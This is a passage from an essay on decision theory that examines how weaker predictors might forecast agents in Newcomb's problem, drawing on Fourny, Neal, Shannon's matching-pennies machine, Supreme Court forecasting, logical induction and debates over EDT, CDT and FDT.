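Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, assumes that players predict each other perfectly and asks what they should then do. In a Nash equilibrium, a player considering a different choice holds everyone else's choice fixed. Fourny instead assumes that if a player had chosen differently, the others would have foreseen it. He takes this idea from the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy. The resulting solution, which he calls the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium, applies to games in which no player is indifferent between two outcomes and nobody randomizes. The procedure for finding it is:

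1. Work out the highest payoff that each player can guarantee itself whatever the others do.
2. Eliminate every outcome that gives some player less than this.
3. Repeat the process with the remaining outcomes until there is at most one left.

In Soares and Fallenstein's Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting guarantees a player at least 1, which eliminates both outcomes in which one player cooperates alone. With only mutual cooperation and mutual defection left, cooperating guarantees 2, which eliminates mutual defection, so both players cooperate.

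Douglas Hofstadter had reached the same answer in 1983 for games that look the same to every player. He argued that ideal reasoners in the same situation must reach the same conclusion, so they only need to compare the outcomes in which they all choose alike. Neal also thinks that perfectly rational agents would choose alike, but he thinks they would all defect in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, because CDT gives the right answer there.

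Fourny's procedure also works for many games in which the players' positions differ. In one of his examples, the only Nash equilibrium gives the players payoffs of 5 and 6, while the procedure leads to an outcome with payoffs of 6 and 8. To reach it, the first player has to turn down a move that would give a higher payoff whatever the second player did, much as a one-boxer turns down the extra $1,000.

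Fourny proves that whenever the procedure leaves an outcome, that outcome is unique and no other would be better for one player without being worse for another. These properties would make it an attractive basis for prediction, but in some games the procedure eliminates every outcome. According to *Contingent Free Choice* (2019), Dupuy had conjectured that his own version of the equilibrium, which he illustrated with games where players take turns, always exists. Fourny's version doesn't exist in Ann and Ben's game. Two rounds of elimination leave only the outcomes in which they meet. Each of them can then guarantee a payoff of 3 by going to their own favourite café, but neither meeting gives both of them 3, so the next round eliminates both outcomes.

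Fourny's reasoning leads to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem because he assumes the predictor would also have been right if the agent had taken both boxes. He doesn't explain how a predictor could become that reliable. He argues that an agent will choose this way as long as it believes others would foresee whatever it did, even if the belief is false.

A predictor that knows an agent has this belief can forecast one-boxing, even if it is less capable than the agent. But the predictor can't infer the belief from the agent's rationality or desire for money. Two players who want as much money as possible, one reasoning as Nash did and the other as Fourny does, would make opposite choices in the same Prisoner's Dilemma.

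## Prediction from base rates and statistical patterns

A predictor that doesn't know how an agent reasons may still know how similar agents have chosen. Neal's realistic predictor would sort participants into groups by features such as education or blood pressure and base its forecasts on how often people in each group take one box.

A feature can help predict a choice without influencing it. Height probably has little effect on how anyone chooses between boxes, but people under 180 cm are more likely to be female, and Neal thinks sex could plausibly affect the choice.

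The differences between groups can also be tiny. Suppose half of all participants belong to a group that one-boxes 50.1% of the time, and the other half to a group that one-boxes 49.9% of the time. A predictor that forecasts one-boxing for the first group and two-boxing for the second will correctly predict 50.1% of one-boxers and 50.1% of two-boxers, which is just above the EDT threshold. But it would need data on about half a million people in each group to detect this difference with any confidence.

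Real differences are probably much larger. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* reports that about 10% of surveyed readers of the website Less Wrong who picked a side favoured two-boxing, compared with 29% of Gardner's correspondents.

### Equal accuracy for one-boxers and two-boxers

In Neal's scheme, each group has three numbers:

- w, the group's share of all participants
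- q, the proportion of the group who take only the opaque box
- p, the probability with which the predictor forecasts one-boxing for a member of the group

The predictor can't change w or q, but it can choose p. Its accuracy for each kind of chooser is then:

Accuracy for one-boxers = sum of (w × q × p) ÷ sum of (w × q)

Accuracy for two-boxers = sum of (w × (1 − q) × (1 − p)) ÷ sum of (w × (1 − q))

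Neal requires these to be equal. In his example, the first group makes up 80% of participants and one-boxes 5% of the time, while the second makes up 20% and one-boxes 55% of the time. Out of 1,000 participants, that gives:

| | First group | Second group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 40 | 110 | 150 |
| Two-boxers | 760 | 90 | 850 |

The obvious method is to forecast the more common choice in each group. The predictor is then right about 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73.3%) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89.4%). To make the two figures equal, it has to forecast one-boxing more often. It already does so for everyone in the second group, so it must also do so for some members of the first, chosen at random. The right probability p for the first group is the solution of:

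(40p + 110) ÷ 150 = 760(1 − p) ÷ 850

This gives p = 0.139 and an accuracy of 0.770 for both kinds of chooser, which is the highest equal accuracy the predictor can reach with these groups.

| Method | One-boxers right | Two-boxers right | All participants right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast two-boxing for everyone | 0% | 100% | 85% |
| Forecast each group's more common choice | 73.3% | 89.4% | 87% |
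| Neal's equal accuracy | 77.0% | 77.0% | 77% |

The first method is right more often overall than Neal's, but its accuracies for one-boxers and two-boxers average only one half, the same as for a predictor that forecast "one box" for all of *Scientific American*'s readers. The second method's accuracies average 81.4%, so it would also be good enough for an agent following EDT. Neal requires the two accuracies to be equal mainly for simplicity, and here the predictor has to make more mistakes to meet that requirement.

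Requiring equal accuracy for one-boxers and two-boxers can make the predictor forecast a group's less common choice. Suppose 10% of participants belong to a group in which 40% one-box, and nobody outside that group one-boxes. The highest equal accuracy is 94.1%, and to reach it the predictor has to forecast one-boxing for 94.1% of the group, although 60% of its members take both boxes.

### Finding out how each group chooses

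The predictor can measure w by sampling people and counting how many fall into each group. Measuring q is harder, because what people say they would do in a hypothetical Newcomb problem may differ from what they would do with a million dollars at stake.

Neal's solution requires what he calls "flexible ethical principles". The predictor tells a sample of people from each group that they face a real Newcomb problem and watches what they choose. It can't yet forecast well, so it has to fake its track record, perhaps by bribing people to claim it predicted their choices correctly.

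People's choices may depend on how accurate they think the predictor is, so the rates it measures apply only to the accuracy it announced. If it announces 70% but can reach only 65% with the resulting rates, it has to start again with new people and a lower figure. Once it finds an accuracy it can achieve when people believe the announcement, it can run real Newcomb problems. The first few participants may still need fake evidence of that accuracy, but later ones can rely on the predictor's real record.

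Neal concedes that this process could fail, because people told that the predictor is 65% accurate might behave in a way that allows only 60% accuracy, and so on down to 50%. He thinks this is unlikely because, although people who trust the predictor less may two-box more often, there is little reason to expect them to become less predictable. If the predictor could be more accurate than it announced, it can lower its accuracy to the announced level by making more of its forecasts at random.

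Narrower groups usually allow better forecasts because one choice is more likely to predominate in them, but the predictor has less data on each. Four yes-or-no features make 16 groups, while twenty make more than a million, and Neal says the predictor would have to observe hundreds of millions of people to count how each of those groups chooses. It could instead use a statistical model in which features interact only in pairs, which reduces the number of values it has to estimate from about two million to 231. Because the model's assumptions are unlikely to be exactly right, Neal suggests using it only to sort people into a few bands, such as those with an estimated 10% to 20% chance of one-boxing, and then measuring the actual rate of one-boxing in each band with a new sample.

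### An experiment with a fictitious program

In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), the psychologists Shafir and Tversky reported an experiment that resembled the first stage of Neal's scheme. They asked 40 participants several dozen questions about Prisoner's Dilemmas, then gave them a Newcomb problem with 20 points in one box and either 250 or nothing in the other. A fictitious program from MIT had supposedly analysed each participant's earlier answers and predicted this choice. They told participants that 92% of the people who took only the second box had found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who took both.

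The claimed accuracies, 92% for one-boxers and 83% for two-boxers, average 87.5%, well above the 54% beyond which evidential decision theory (EDT) favors one-boxing for these payoffs. In the experiment, 65% of participants one-boxed. Neal points out that only about a dollar was at stake and that participants probably spent little time deliberating, so they may have chosen differently from people in a proper Newcomb problem.

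Shafir and Tversky then looked for a rule that would have predicted the choices from the earlier answers. They found a simple one that correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal warns that these figures are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky picked the rule using the same 40 people they tested it on. If someone tried 100 rules on 40 people, and each rule was no better than a coin toss, they could expect the best one to be right about 70% of the time by luck. The sample also included only 14 two-boxers, so one more mistake among them would have lowered the 71% figure by seven percentage points.

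A fair test would have applied the rule to new people. Neal still finds it plausible that Shafir and Tversky could have reached an accuracy well above 50% with his procedure. Their results don't establish this, but they suggest that people's answers to other questions may contain some information about their choice.

### Machines that guessed people's next move

Two machines built at Bell Labs in the 1950s, one by David Hagelbarger and one by Claude Shannon, are better evidence that a simple predictor can beat a cleverer target. Both played matching pennies against people and won a round by showing the same side of the coin as their opponent. Hagelbarger's paper, *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (1956), presents his machine as a step towards computers that could adjust to the changing needs of telephone customers.

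Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020), in *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*, describe both designs. Hagelbarger's machine distinguished eight situations, according to whether it had won the round before last, whether it had then repeated or changed its own move, and whether it had won the last round. In each situation, it worked like this:

1. A counter running from −3 to +3 went up when repeating the previous move would have won, and down when changing it would have won.
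2. If the machine had won the last two times it was in this situation, it followed the counter.
3. If it had won one of those two rounds, it followed the counter with probability 3/4.
4. If it had lost both, it repeated or changed its move at random.

The limits on the counter made the machine forget old habits, so it could adapt when a player changed tactics.

Shannon's machine used about half as many relays. It tracked eight situations of the same kind, but from the opponent's side. If the opponent had repeated their move the last two times a situation came up, or changed it both times, the machine predicted that they would do the same again. Otherwise it guessed at random. This took two bits of memory per situation, or 16 bits in total, the figure given in a South China Morning Post review of a book by William Poundstone. According to Poundstone, the machine beat everyone who played against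 it.

Hagelbarger's machine won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, or 53.3%, according to *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019). That is about 320 more wins than chance would give, far too many to be luck. The machine won a round only by matching its opponent's choice, so 53.3% is also its accuracy as a predictor. This accuracy would be above the EDT threshold in the standard Newcomb problem if it were the same for both choices.

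The machines could do this because people are bad at choosing randomly. In the memo on his machine, quoted by LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)*, Shannon wrote that it was closer to Edgar Allan Poe's approach to the game than to that of the mathematician John von Neumann. Von Neumann had analysed the game using game theory, while Poe, in "The Purloined Letter", had written about a player who wins by reading his opponents.

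A modern program by Tian and colleagues beat 27 of 30 volunteers. It models players as reasoning at different levels. A player may expect the opponent to repeat their last move, may expect the opponent to reason that way, or may think further steps ahead. After each round, the program updates its estimates of how this particular player switches levels after a win or a loss.

More complicated machines aren't necessarily better predictors. Shannon's and Hagelbarger's machines played several thousand rounds against each other, and Shannon's smaller one won by about 55 to 45. When Breazu and colleagues simulated both machines, Shannon's won all ten games of 200 rounds, by an average of about 113 to 87. After 50 rounds, though, Hagelbarger's was ahead in three of the ten games. The researchers suggest that the machines had too little data by then, so the results were close to random.

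Either machine could only guess on the first round, when it would have no data, so both are poor models of a Newcomb predictor that meets each agent only once.

### Forecasting the Supreme Court

A predictor can also learn from a target's decisions in other cases. *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004) compared how well a statistical model and legal experts forecast US Supreme Court decisions. *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004) describes the same experiment in detail.

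The model learned from all 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided together. It used only six features of each case: which appeals court it came from, its subject area, the type of party bringing the case, the type of party on the other side, whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative, and whether the party bringing the case argued that a law or practice was unconstitutional. From these, the researchers built classification trees, series of simple questions that end in a forecast. For example, the first question in Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's tree for cases that weren't expected to be unanimous was whether the lower court's ruling was liberal. If it was, the forecast was that she would vote to reverse it.

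The 83 experts were much better informed. Seventy-one were academics and 12 were appellate attorneys, and 38 of the 83 had clerked for Supreme Court justices. They could use any information, including the parties' briefs and what they knew of the justices' views. They made their forecasts before oral argument, in cases within their own specialties.

| | Model | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes of 68 cases | 75.0% | 59.1% |
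| Individual justices' votes | 66.7% | 67.9% |

The small difference on individual votes could easily be due to chance. The model did better on outcomes largely because it was better at predicting O'Connor, whose vote was often decisive. But its advantage is less certain if the experts' forecasts are combined. The experts' majority view on each case was right in 40 cases, wrong in 21 and inconclusive in seven. Martin and colleagues also warn that another term or group of experts might have produced a different result.

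The Supreme Court generally reverses more of the decisions it reviews than it affirms, so a predictor that always forecast reversal would do better than a coin toss. Like a predictor that forecasts "two boxes" for everyone, it wouldn't need to tell the cases apart. The model's 75% accuracy therefore doesn't measure its skill directly. The comparison with the experts is more informative, because they could also have forecast reversal every time.

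The model had no information about the law, and this sometimes led to errors. In 2003, the court decided two cases about affirmative action at the University of Michigan, one on law school admissions and one on undergraduate admissions. The six features were the same in both, so the model forecast that O'Connor would vote to reverse in both, and it was right only about the undergraduate case. Experts did better than the model in cases about judicial power, which often depended on narrow points of procedure. In one of these, all three experts correctly forecast that the court would unanimously affirm, while the model forecast a 5–4 reversal.

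A statistical predictor can do well without following a target's reasoning, even when the target is an expert and the stakes are high. It does worst when the decision depends on details left out of the groups it uses to make predictions. A very capable agent may notice more of these details than a less capable one, so the argument from capability may have some force against statistical predictors too, but only when the details change the agent's choice.

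### Learning frequencies for facts that take too long to compute

If the agent is a program, its choice may follow logically from its code and situation, even though the predictor has no time to work it out. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this kind of ignorance, because it assumes logical omniscience. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) points out that a logically omniscient reasoner would have to be as certain of the 87,653rd digit of π as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

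Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner that assigns probabilities to all statements in a formal language and revises them every day, while a slow process proves theorems. They treat each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits at its prices while risking only a limited amount. A strategy is efficient if the time needed to compute each day's trades grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of days.

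Suppose the reasoner prices shares in "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 5 cents each for a long series of distant digits, and a tenth of those digits are 7s. A trader who bought every share would make an average of 5 cents on each, and the profits would grow without limit. If the price stayed at 15 cents, a trader could profit by selling. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents, unless there is an efficient way to tell which digits are more likely to be 7s. Traders could use such a method to profit even at 10 cents, so the reasoner would have to learn it.

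Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the truth of a series of statements looks random to every efficient method, a reasoner that meets their criterion learns how often the statements are true. It also learns any pattern in the statements that an efficient method can describe, often long before it could check the individual statements. They give an algorithm that meets the criterion, so such a reasoner is possible in principle.

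The second result is the useful one for a Newcomb predictor. If 70% of an endless series of programs one-box, each facing the boxes once, and no efficient method can identify which ones, the reasoner learns to give each program a 70% chance of one-boxing. A predictor that forecasts one-boxing every time is right about all the one-boxers and none of the two-boxers, so its average accuracy across the two groups is again only one half. But if programs with a certain main routine one-box and the rest two-box, and an efficient test can recognize the routine, the reasoner will learn to distinguish them. It could then forecast the choices of programs that take far too long for it to run.

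These guarantees hold only in the long run, so the reasoner's probabilities may still be badly wrong at any particular point in the series. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their bounds on how quickly the reasoner learns are poor, and they call their account "ultimately impractical".

### A new kind of agent

All of these methods depend on past cases that resemble the next one, so they work less well on new kinds of agents. For example, they would work less well on a newly invented kind of reasoning program if only ten such programs had ever faced the boxes.

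The predictor could put all the new programs in one group and estimate how often they one-box. Even knowing the exact rate wouldn't help it tell one-boxers from two-boxers. If it predicts one-boxing with probability p for every program, its accuracy is p for one-boxers and 1 − p for two-boxers, and these are equal only at 0.5. To do better, it has to find features that distinguish the new one-boxers from the new two-boxers. With ten past cases, it will easily find features that fit only by chance. Someone who tried 100 worthless rules on ten programs could expect about one of them to be right at least nine times.

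The predictor might also use rates from older kinds of agent, but it must then decide which kind is the right comparison. Programs by the same designers may have one-boxed 80% of the time, and programs with similar mathematical ability 30% of the time. If the new program is the first to belong to both groups, those rates are compatible with any probability that it will one-box. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. More data on the older programs would make both rates more precise but wouldn't show which one to use.

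A predictor can have a good overall record and still be bad at predicting unusual agents. Neal imagines a predictor that is 99% accurate about philosophy graduate students, and a student who used to be a military intelligence officer. Such students could be so rare that the predictor would still be 99% accurate overall even if it had no skill at predicting them. The first few new programs in a large population of familiar agents could also be too rare to noticeably lower a predictor's overall accuracy.

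Neal's staged trials would help only if enough of the new agents exist and the deception works. If a program has few copies or relatives, the trials may use up most of the agents the predictor wanted to forecast, because each agent may take part only once. A capable agent might also realize that the witnesses were bribed and choose differently than it would in a real Newcomb problem. The Supreme Court model had the advantage of 628 real decisions by the same nine people. According to *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (2016), the model's designers built it for a single term.

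Prediction is much more likely to succeed if the new agents are copies of one program. If they all use the same fixed procedure in the same situation, one past choice is enough to predict the rest. However, observing a thousand of these choices instead of one does not make it any easier to predict a program with a different design.

The predictor can also forecast that a program that follows CDT will two-box, even if the program is the first of its kind. But the predictor must first find out how the program decides, which it was using statistics to avoid.

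## When a statistical prediction gives the agent a reason to choose differently

A predictor can be right about most agents and still give a particular agent no reason to one-box. Neal's two-group predictor, for example, is right about 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. It predicts one-boxing for everyone in the second group and for a randomly chosen 13.9% of the first.

Suppose an agent doesn't know which group it belongs to. The second group contains 110 of every 150 one-boxers but only 90 of every 850 two-boxers, so one-boxing is evidence of belonging to it. Everyone in that group finds the opaque box full. The agent's probability that the box is full is 77% if it one-boxes and 23% if it two-boxes. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth about $770,000 and two-boxing about $231,000.

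Now suppose the agent knows that it is in the first group and knows the predictor's rule. This knowledge screens off the agent's choice from the prediction, so the choice gives no further evidence about what is in the box. The agent therefore gives a 13.9% chance that the box is full, whatever it chooses. One-boxing is worth about $139,000 and two-boxing about $140,000, so an agent following EDT takes both boxes.

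This knowledge doesn't make the agent harder to predict. If the agent takes both boxes, there is an 86.1% chance that the predictor foresaw it, which is higher than the predictor's average accuracy. But the predictor would have been just as likely to forecast two-boxing if the agent had taken one box.

### Neal's condition and the philosophy student

Neal therefore requires more than an accurate predictor for a Newcomb problem. Nothing the agent knows while deliberating may change the probability it assigns to the forecast being right, given its choice. This includes facts the predictor never learned, such as that the agent hated its decision theory course or has just thought of a clever argument for two-boxing.

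He illustrates the condition with a scene by the philosophers Viger, Hefer and Viger. On a game show, a predictor named Cassandra is right 99% of the time. A single parent takes one box and wins the million while a group of philosophy students scoffs. One of the students is the next contestant, and Cassandra has asked her only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She takes both boxes, finds the opaque one empty and leaves with $1,000.

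Viger and his co-authors favour one-boxing and seem to be making fun of the student who takes both boxes, but Neal thinks she chose correctly. She knows from her classmates' scoffing that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes, and that Cassandra had no other information to base the prediction on. She can therefore work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty, and that taking only that box would leave her with nothing.

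If she had just started her studies and hadn't heard what her classmates thought, her own choice might be her best evidence of how philosophy students choose. If she considered herself typical of them, one-boxing would be good news about Cassandra's forecast.

Less complete knowledge usually weakens the evidence without removing it. Neal considers cases in which a predictor is 70% accurate across two groups, and the agent knows its own group but not how either group tends to choose. If the groups are equally large, the agent should still think the forecast is 70% likely to be right. If its own group contains only 20% of participants, the figure falls to 63.1%, because the predictor could do badly with a small group and still be 70% accurate overall.

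In one of his more lopsided examples, the agent starts with different expectations about the two groups. It concludes that the forecast is 76.9% likely to be right if the agent one-boxes and only 28.7% likely to be right if the agent two-boxes. This clearly violates Neal's condition, but the two figures average 52.8%, which is still above the EDT threshold. One-boxing is worth $769,000 and two-boxing $714,000. So EDT can recommend one-boxing in many cases that Neal wouldn't count as proper Newcomb problems.

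### The tickle defence

Some defenders of EDT have argued that a rational agent always knows enough about itself to screen off its choice. They developed the argument to address the smoking lesion problem, which is much like Nozick's story of the scholarly gene. Susan enjoys smoking and believes that it doesn't cause cancer, but that a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Nearly everyone agrees that she should smoke, but smoking is evidence that she has the lesion, so EDT seems to imply that she shouldn't.

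According to the tickle defence, the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a desire for cigarettes, the "tickle". Once Susan notices the desire, she already has evidence that she has the lesion. She learns nothing more about the lesion from whether she then smokes, so she may as well enjoy the cigarette.

In the early 1980s, the philosopher Ellery Eells extended this to any rational agent who knows its own beliefs and desires. He assumed that whatever causes both the choice and the bad outcome affects the choice only through those beliefs and desires. If he is right, a sufficiently self-aware agent following EDT will take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as an agent following CDT does.

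But agents may have to deliberate to find out what they believe and want, and their deliberation can get stuck. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains an objection by the philosopher Brian Skyrms. Let the gap be the agent's probability that the box is full if it one-boxes, minus its probability that the box is full if it two-boxes. Under EDT, the advantage of one-boxing is:

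gap × $1,000,000 − $1,000

Skyrms supposed that the gap is large while the agent is undecided and shrinks towards zero as the agent becomes sure of what it will do. An undecided agent therefore starts to lean towards one-boxing, and continues until the gap reaches 0.001, when the two options look equally good. If it leaned any further, two-boxing would look better and it would lean back. So it ends up almost, but not completely, sure that it will one-box.

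Huttegger replies that the agent has no reason to stop thinking at that point, because while a gap remains, it can still learn something about itself that bears on what is in the box. In his model, the agent keeps examining its own attitudes even when the options look equally good, so the gap keeps shrinking and the agent eventually settles on two-boxing. The result depends on his assumption that self-examination will close the gap completely. He accepts that EDT and CDT can still disagree when an agent doesn't expect to be fully effective.

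Removing the gap also doesn't always make EDT agree with the common-sense answer. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* points out that Eells's conclusion follows only if the right act is better in every state of the world. Two-boxing meets this condition, at least when the agent can't be a simulation, but in some related problems the right act does not.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends one-boxing, uses the tickle defence to separate the smoking lesion from Newcomb's problem. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, he accepts that Susan should smoke if she can sense the tickle, but Neal reports that he concludes the case then can't be used to determine whether EDT or CDT is correct. Ahmed also thinks it absurd to suggest that the lesion works by changing which decision theory people follow. The lesion would cause smoking just as much among people who had never heard that smoking was evidence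 of anything, and EDT and CDT give those people the same advice.

Neal answers with a story in which everyone wants to smoke and knows that smoking is a sign of cancer but not a cause. The smokers and non-smokers then have the same beliefs and desires, so the lesion can only affect how they decide. Nobody feels a tickle beforehand, and EDT seems to advise against smoking. Eells would object that rational people all use the correct decision rule, whether or not they have a lesion. Neal replies that many careful people must be using the wrong rule, given the decades of argument about Newcomb's problem.

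Neal's story is far-fetched, but it shows a gap in the tickle defence. In Newcomb's problem, everyone wants the money and knows the rules, so people choose differently mainly because they reason differently, and an agent may not know what it will conclude until it has finished reasoning.

### How much a capable agent needs to know

More capable agents may well know more about themselves and about how others predict them. This supports the objection from superior intelligence in another way, which doesn't require the agent to be hard to predict. A very capable agent might find out which trait a predictor uses, check whether it has that trait, and conclude that its choice is no evidence about the box.

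By the gap formula, the agent has to be nearly certain of this knowledge before EDT recommends two-boxing. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that it knows the forecast for its nationality and that the predictor looked at nothing else, but leaves a 1% chance that the predictor found a nearly perfect way to foresee its choice. The gap is then about 0.01, which makes one-boxing better by about $9,000 under EDT. With the standard payoffs, EDT recommends two-boxing only if the agent is more than 99.9% sure that its choice is screened off. If the million were only $10,000, being 90% sure would be enough.

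Even if the agent knows the predictor's method, it must also know its own trait. Neal suggests that a predictor could use features that few people know about themselves, such as their brain volume or which variants of certain genes they have. The predictor could also keep its categories secret. An agent that could measure its own brain or steal the predictor's files would overcome these obstacles, but it would succeed because of its information about this predictor. A much less capable agent could do the same with help from someone on the predictor's staff.

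### Neal's case for taking both boxes

Even when the agent's choice isn't screened off, Neal thinks it should take both boxes from a predictor that relies on group statistics. The two-group example supports him. These are the average winnings of everyone who faces that predictor:

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| First group | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Second group | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
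| All participants | $770,000 | $231,000 |

One-boxers are much richer than two-boxers on average, but only because the predictor fills the box for a larger share of them. Among agents whose box was filled, one-boxers are $1,000 poorer than two-boxers, and the same is true among agents whose box was left empty. An agent's decision to take one box doesn't affect whether the predictor filled it.

Neal makes the same point with a simpler, "impersonal" Newcomb problem. The predictor makes a single forecast for everyone. It fills all the opaque boxes if most people in the population would one-box and leaves them all empty otherwise. Participants know that either 80% or 20% of people one-box, but not which. Neal suggests choosing a population that nobody knows much about, such as Canadians who bought a can of tomato soup in the last week.

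If you think both figures equally likely and consider yourself typical, your choice is evidence of what the majority does. One-boxing raises your probability of a full box to 80%, and two-boxing lowers it to 20%. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth $800,000 and two-boxing is worth $201,000. But everyone's opaque box has the same contents, so every two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more than every one-boxer, and the one-boxers can't cite their winnings as proof that they chose well.

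Neal thinks the ordinary problem looks different only because the connections between people's choices are so complicated. He imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians who differ in religion, reading and food, where a predictor is right 80% of the time. The predictor might use church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. Neal argues that if you knew exactly how these things were connected to your choice, you would take both boxes whatever the connection was, so you should take both even without knowing it.

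The philosopher John Pollock made a similar argument about a predictor that bases its prediction on a gene. He argued that once you had seen your test results, you would take both boxes whichever variant you had, so you should do the same without the test. Ahmed's reply is the best answer available to a one-boxer. Before the test, your choice is evidence about what is in the box, and afterwards it isn't, so you face two different problems and can rationally choose differently. Anyone who assumes that this change in the evidence doesn't matter, because your choice has no causal influence either way, is assuming that evidential decision theory is false.

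Ahmed is right that Pollock's argument won't persuade someone who already accepts EDT. But one-boxers still have to explain why evidence of belonging to a lucky group is a reason to choose differently, when the choice does nothing to put the agent in that group. They usually answer that their policy earns more on average. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, replies that this doesn't show much, because almost any theory earns less than almost any other in some cases, and he gives one in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT. The average is particularly weak support for one-boxing in the two-group example, since two-boxers earn more within each group.

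### MacAskill's objection to functional decision theory

FDT seems to let an agent ignore group statistics and still one-box against predictors that model the agent. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that this is a weakness, because predictors needn't run anything like the agent's decision procedure. Scots might tend to one-box and the English to two-box, and the predictor might only check where you are from. Or the predictor might have painted the transparent box green, knowing that you find it hard to resist your favourite colour. FDT would treat these as mere correlations and recommend two-boxing. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people are like this, so FDT would recommend two-boxing in most Newcomb problems, even though one-boxing was supposed to be a main reason for accepting FDT.

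Abram Demski suggested to MacAskill that defenders of FDT could accept this. A commenter on MacAskill's post develops the idea by distinguishing evidential Newcomb problems, in which the choice is evidence about the prediction, from functional ones, in which the prediction depends on the output of the agent's decision procedure. FDT is meant to recommend one-boxing only in functional problems.

This seems the best reply, because it treats nationality like the smoking lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares want a theory that recommends both one-boxing and smoking, so they can't count every correlation in favour of one-boxing. MacAskill objects that the usual case for one-boxing never depended on how the predictor worked. That is true of the argument from average winnings, but that argument is much less convincing when the predictor relies on group membership.

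The reply still needs a way to tell which predictions depend on the decision procedure. A natural test is whether the prediction would have differed if the procedure had given a different output for this problem.

By this test, even a very crude clue can sometimes give the agent a reason to choose differently. Suppose a thousand copies of a program will each face the boxes once, and the predictor has seen one of them take a single box. It then identifies the other copies by their labels and forecasts one-boxing for each, without knowing anything about how the program reasons. If the program's procedure had output two-boxing instead, the observed copy would have taken both boxes, and the predictor would have made a different forecast for the others. So an FDT agent that is one of these copies should one-box.

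Nationality usually fails the test, because most other Scots would have chosen as they did even if your reasoning had come out differently. The commenter describes a case in between. Suppose 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and it is part of the reason you and they take both boxes. If your reasoning had led you to one-box, theirs might have too. With a predictor that goes by the majority, their switch could change the forecast if 55% of all Scots take both boxes, but not if 80% do.

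MacAskill also argues that if a simple physical process were gradually made more like a predictor, FDT would at some point switch abruptly from two-boxing to one-boxing. The commenter replies that other theories also switch abruptly. When two options are almost equally good, a tiny change in the expected value of one can reverse any theory's recommendation, and a small change in causal structure can suddenly change CDT's advice.

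A harder problem is that there may be no fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign before a number whenever ours wouldn't, and omits it whenever ours would. It might be calculating something different, or it might use the minus sign to mean "positive". The commenter grants that defenders of FDT haven't solved this, though he thinks anyone who explains minds as computations faces the same problem. There is little practical doubt that identical copies of a program run the same algorithm, but it is much less clear how similar two people's reasoning must be to count as the same.

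### Three predictors with the same accuracy

Suppose three predictors are each right 75% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers. An agent that follows EDT and knows only this figure values one-boxing at $750,000 and two-boxing at $251,000 against all of them. But they work in different ways:

- The trait reader looks up the agent's group and forecasts from past choices by members of that group.
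- The disposition reader finds out which way the agent tends to choose in such problems. A quarter of agents go against their tendency for reasons nobody can foresee.
- The simulator tosses a coin. On tails, it runs an exact simulation of the agent and fills the box if the simulation one-boxes. On heads, it fills the box at random, with an even chance of each result.

| | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
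| Trait reader | Two boxes | One box, unless the agent knows its group and the forecast for it | Two boxes, unless the group shares the agent's decision procedure |
| Disposition reader | Two boxes | One box, unless the agent already knows its tendency | One box, if the tendency comes from the agent's decision procedure |
| Simulator | One box, if the agent may be the simulation and wants the real agent to get the money | One box | One box |

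The simulator is adapted from an example in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024). Philosophers disagree about what probability the agent should assign to being the simulation. One method gives 1/4 and another gives 1/3, because two agents face the choice if the coin lands tails and only one does if it lands heads. Under CDT, one-boxing is better either way, by about $249,000 with the first figure and $333,000 with the second.

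A trait reader doesn't have to be very capable, but ordinarily only EDT gives the agent a reason to one-box against it, and only while the agent lacks the right information. The simulator can be less clever than the agent, but it needs a copy of the agent and enough time to run it. The disposition reader is the most important of the three for the objection from superior intelligence. A predictor that understands one readable rule in a vast program can foresee the program's choice, and the forecast depends on the same rule the program will use to decide.

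Self-knowledge is also a less reliable way to evade the disposition reader. An agent that takes both boxes whenever it notices a tendency to one-box is really a two-boxer, like the randomizing agent that abandons its plan, so a competent disposition reader will have left the box empty.

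## When the agent can work out what a weaker predictor will say

An agent with much more computing power than its predictor may be able to reproduce the forecast before it chooses. Doing so can cost the agent nearly a million dollars, even if it only wants the money and isn't trying to prove the predictor wrong.

The AI researcher Gary Drescher described such a case, known as "agent simulates predictor" (ASP), in April 2010. He had distilled it from versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Wei Dai, one of the inventors of UDT, and others had already discussed. Vladimir Slepnev posted it online the next year, with Drescher's permission, in *Example decision theory problem*.

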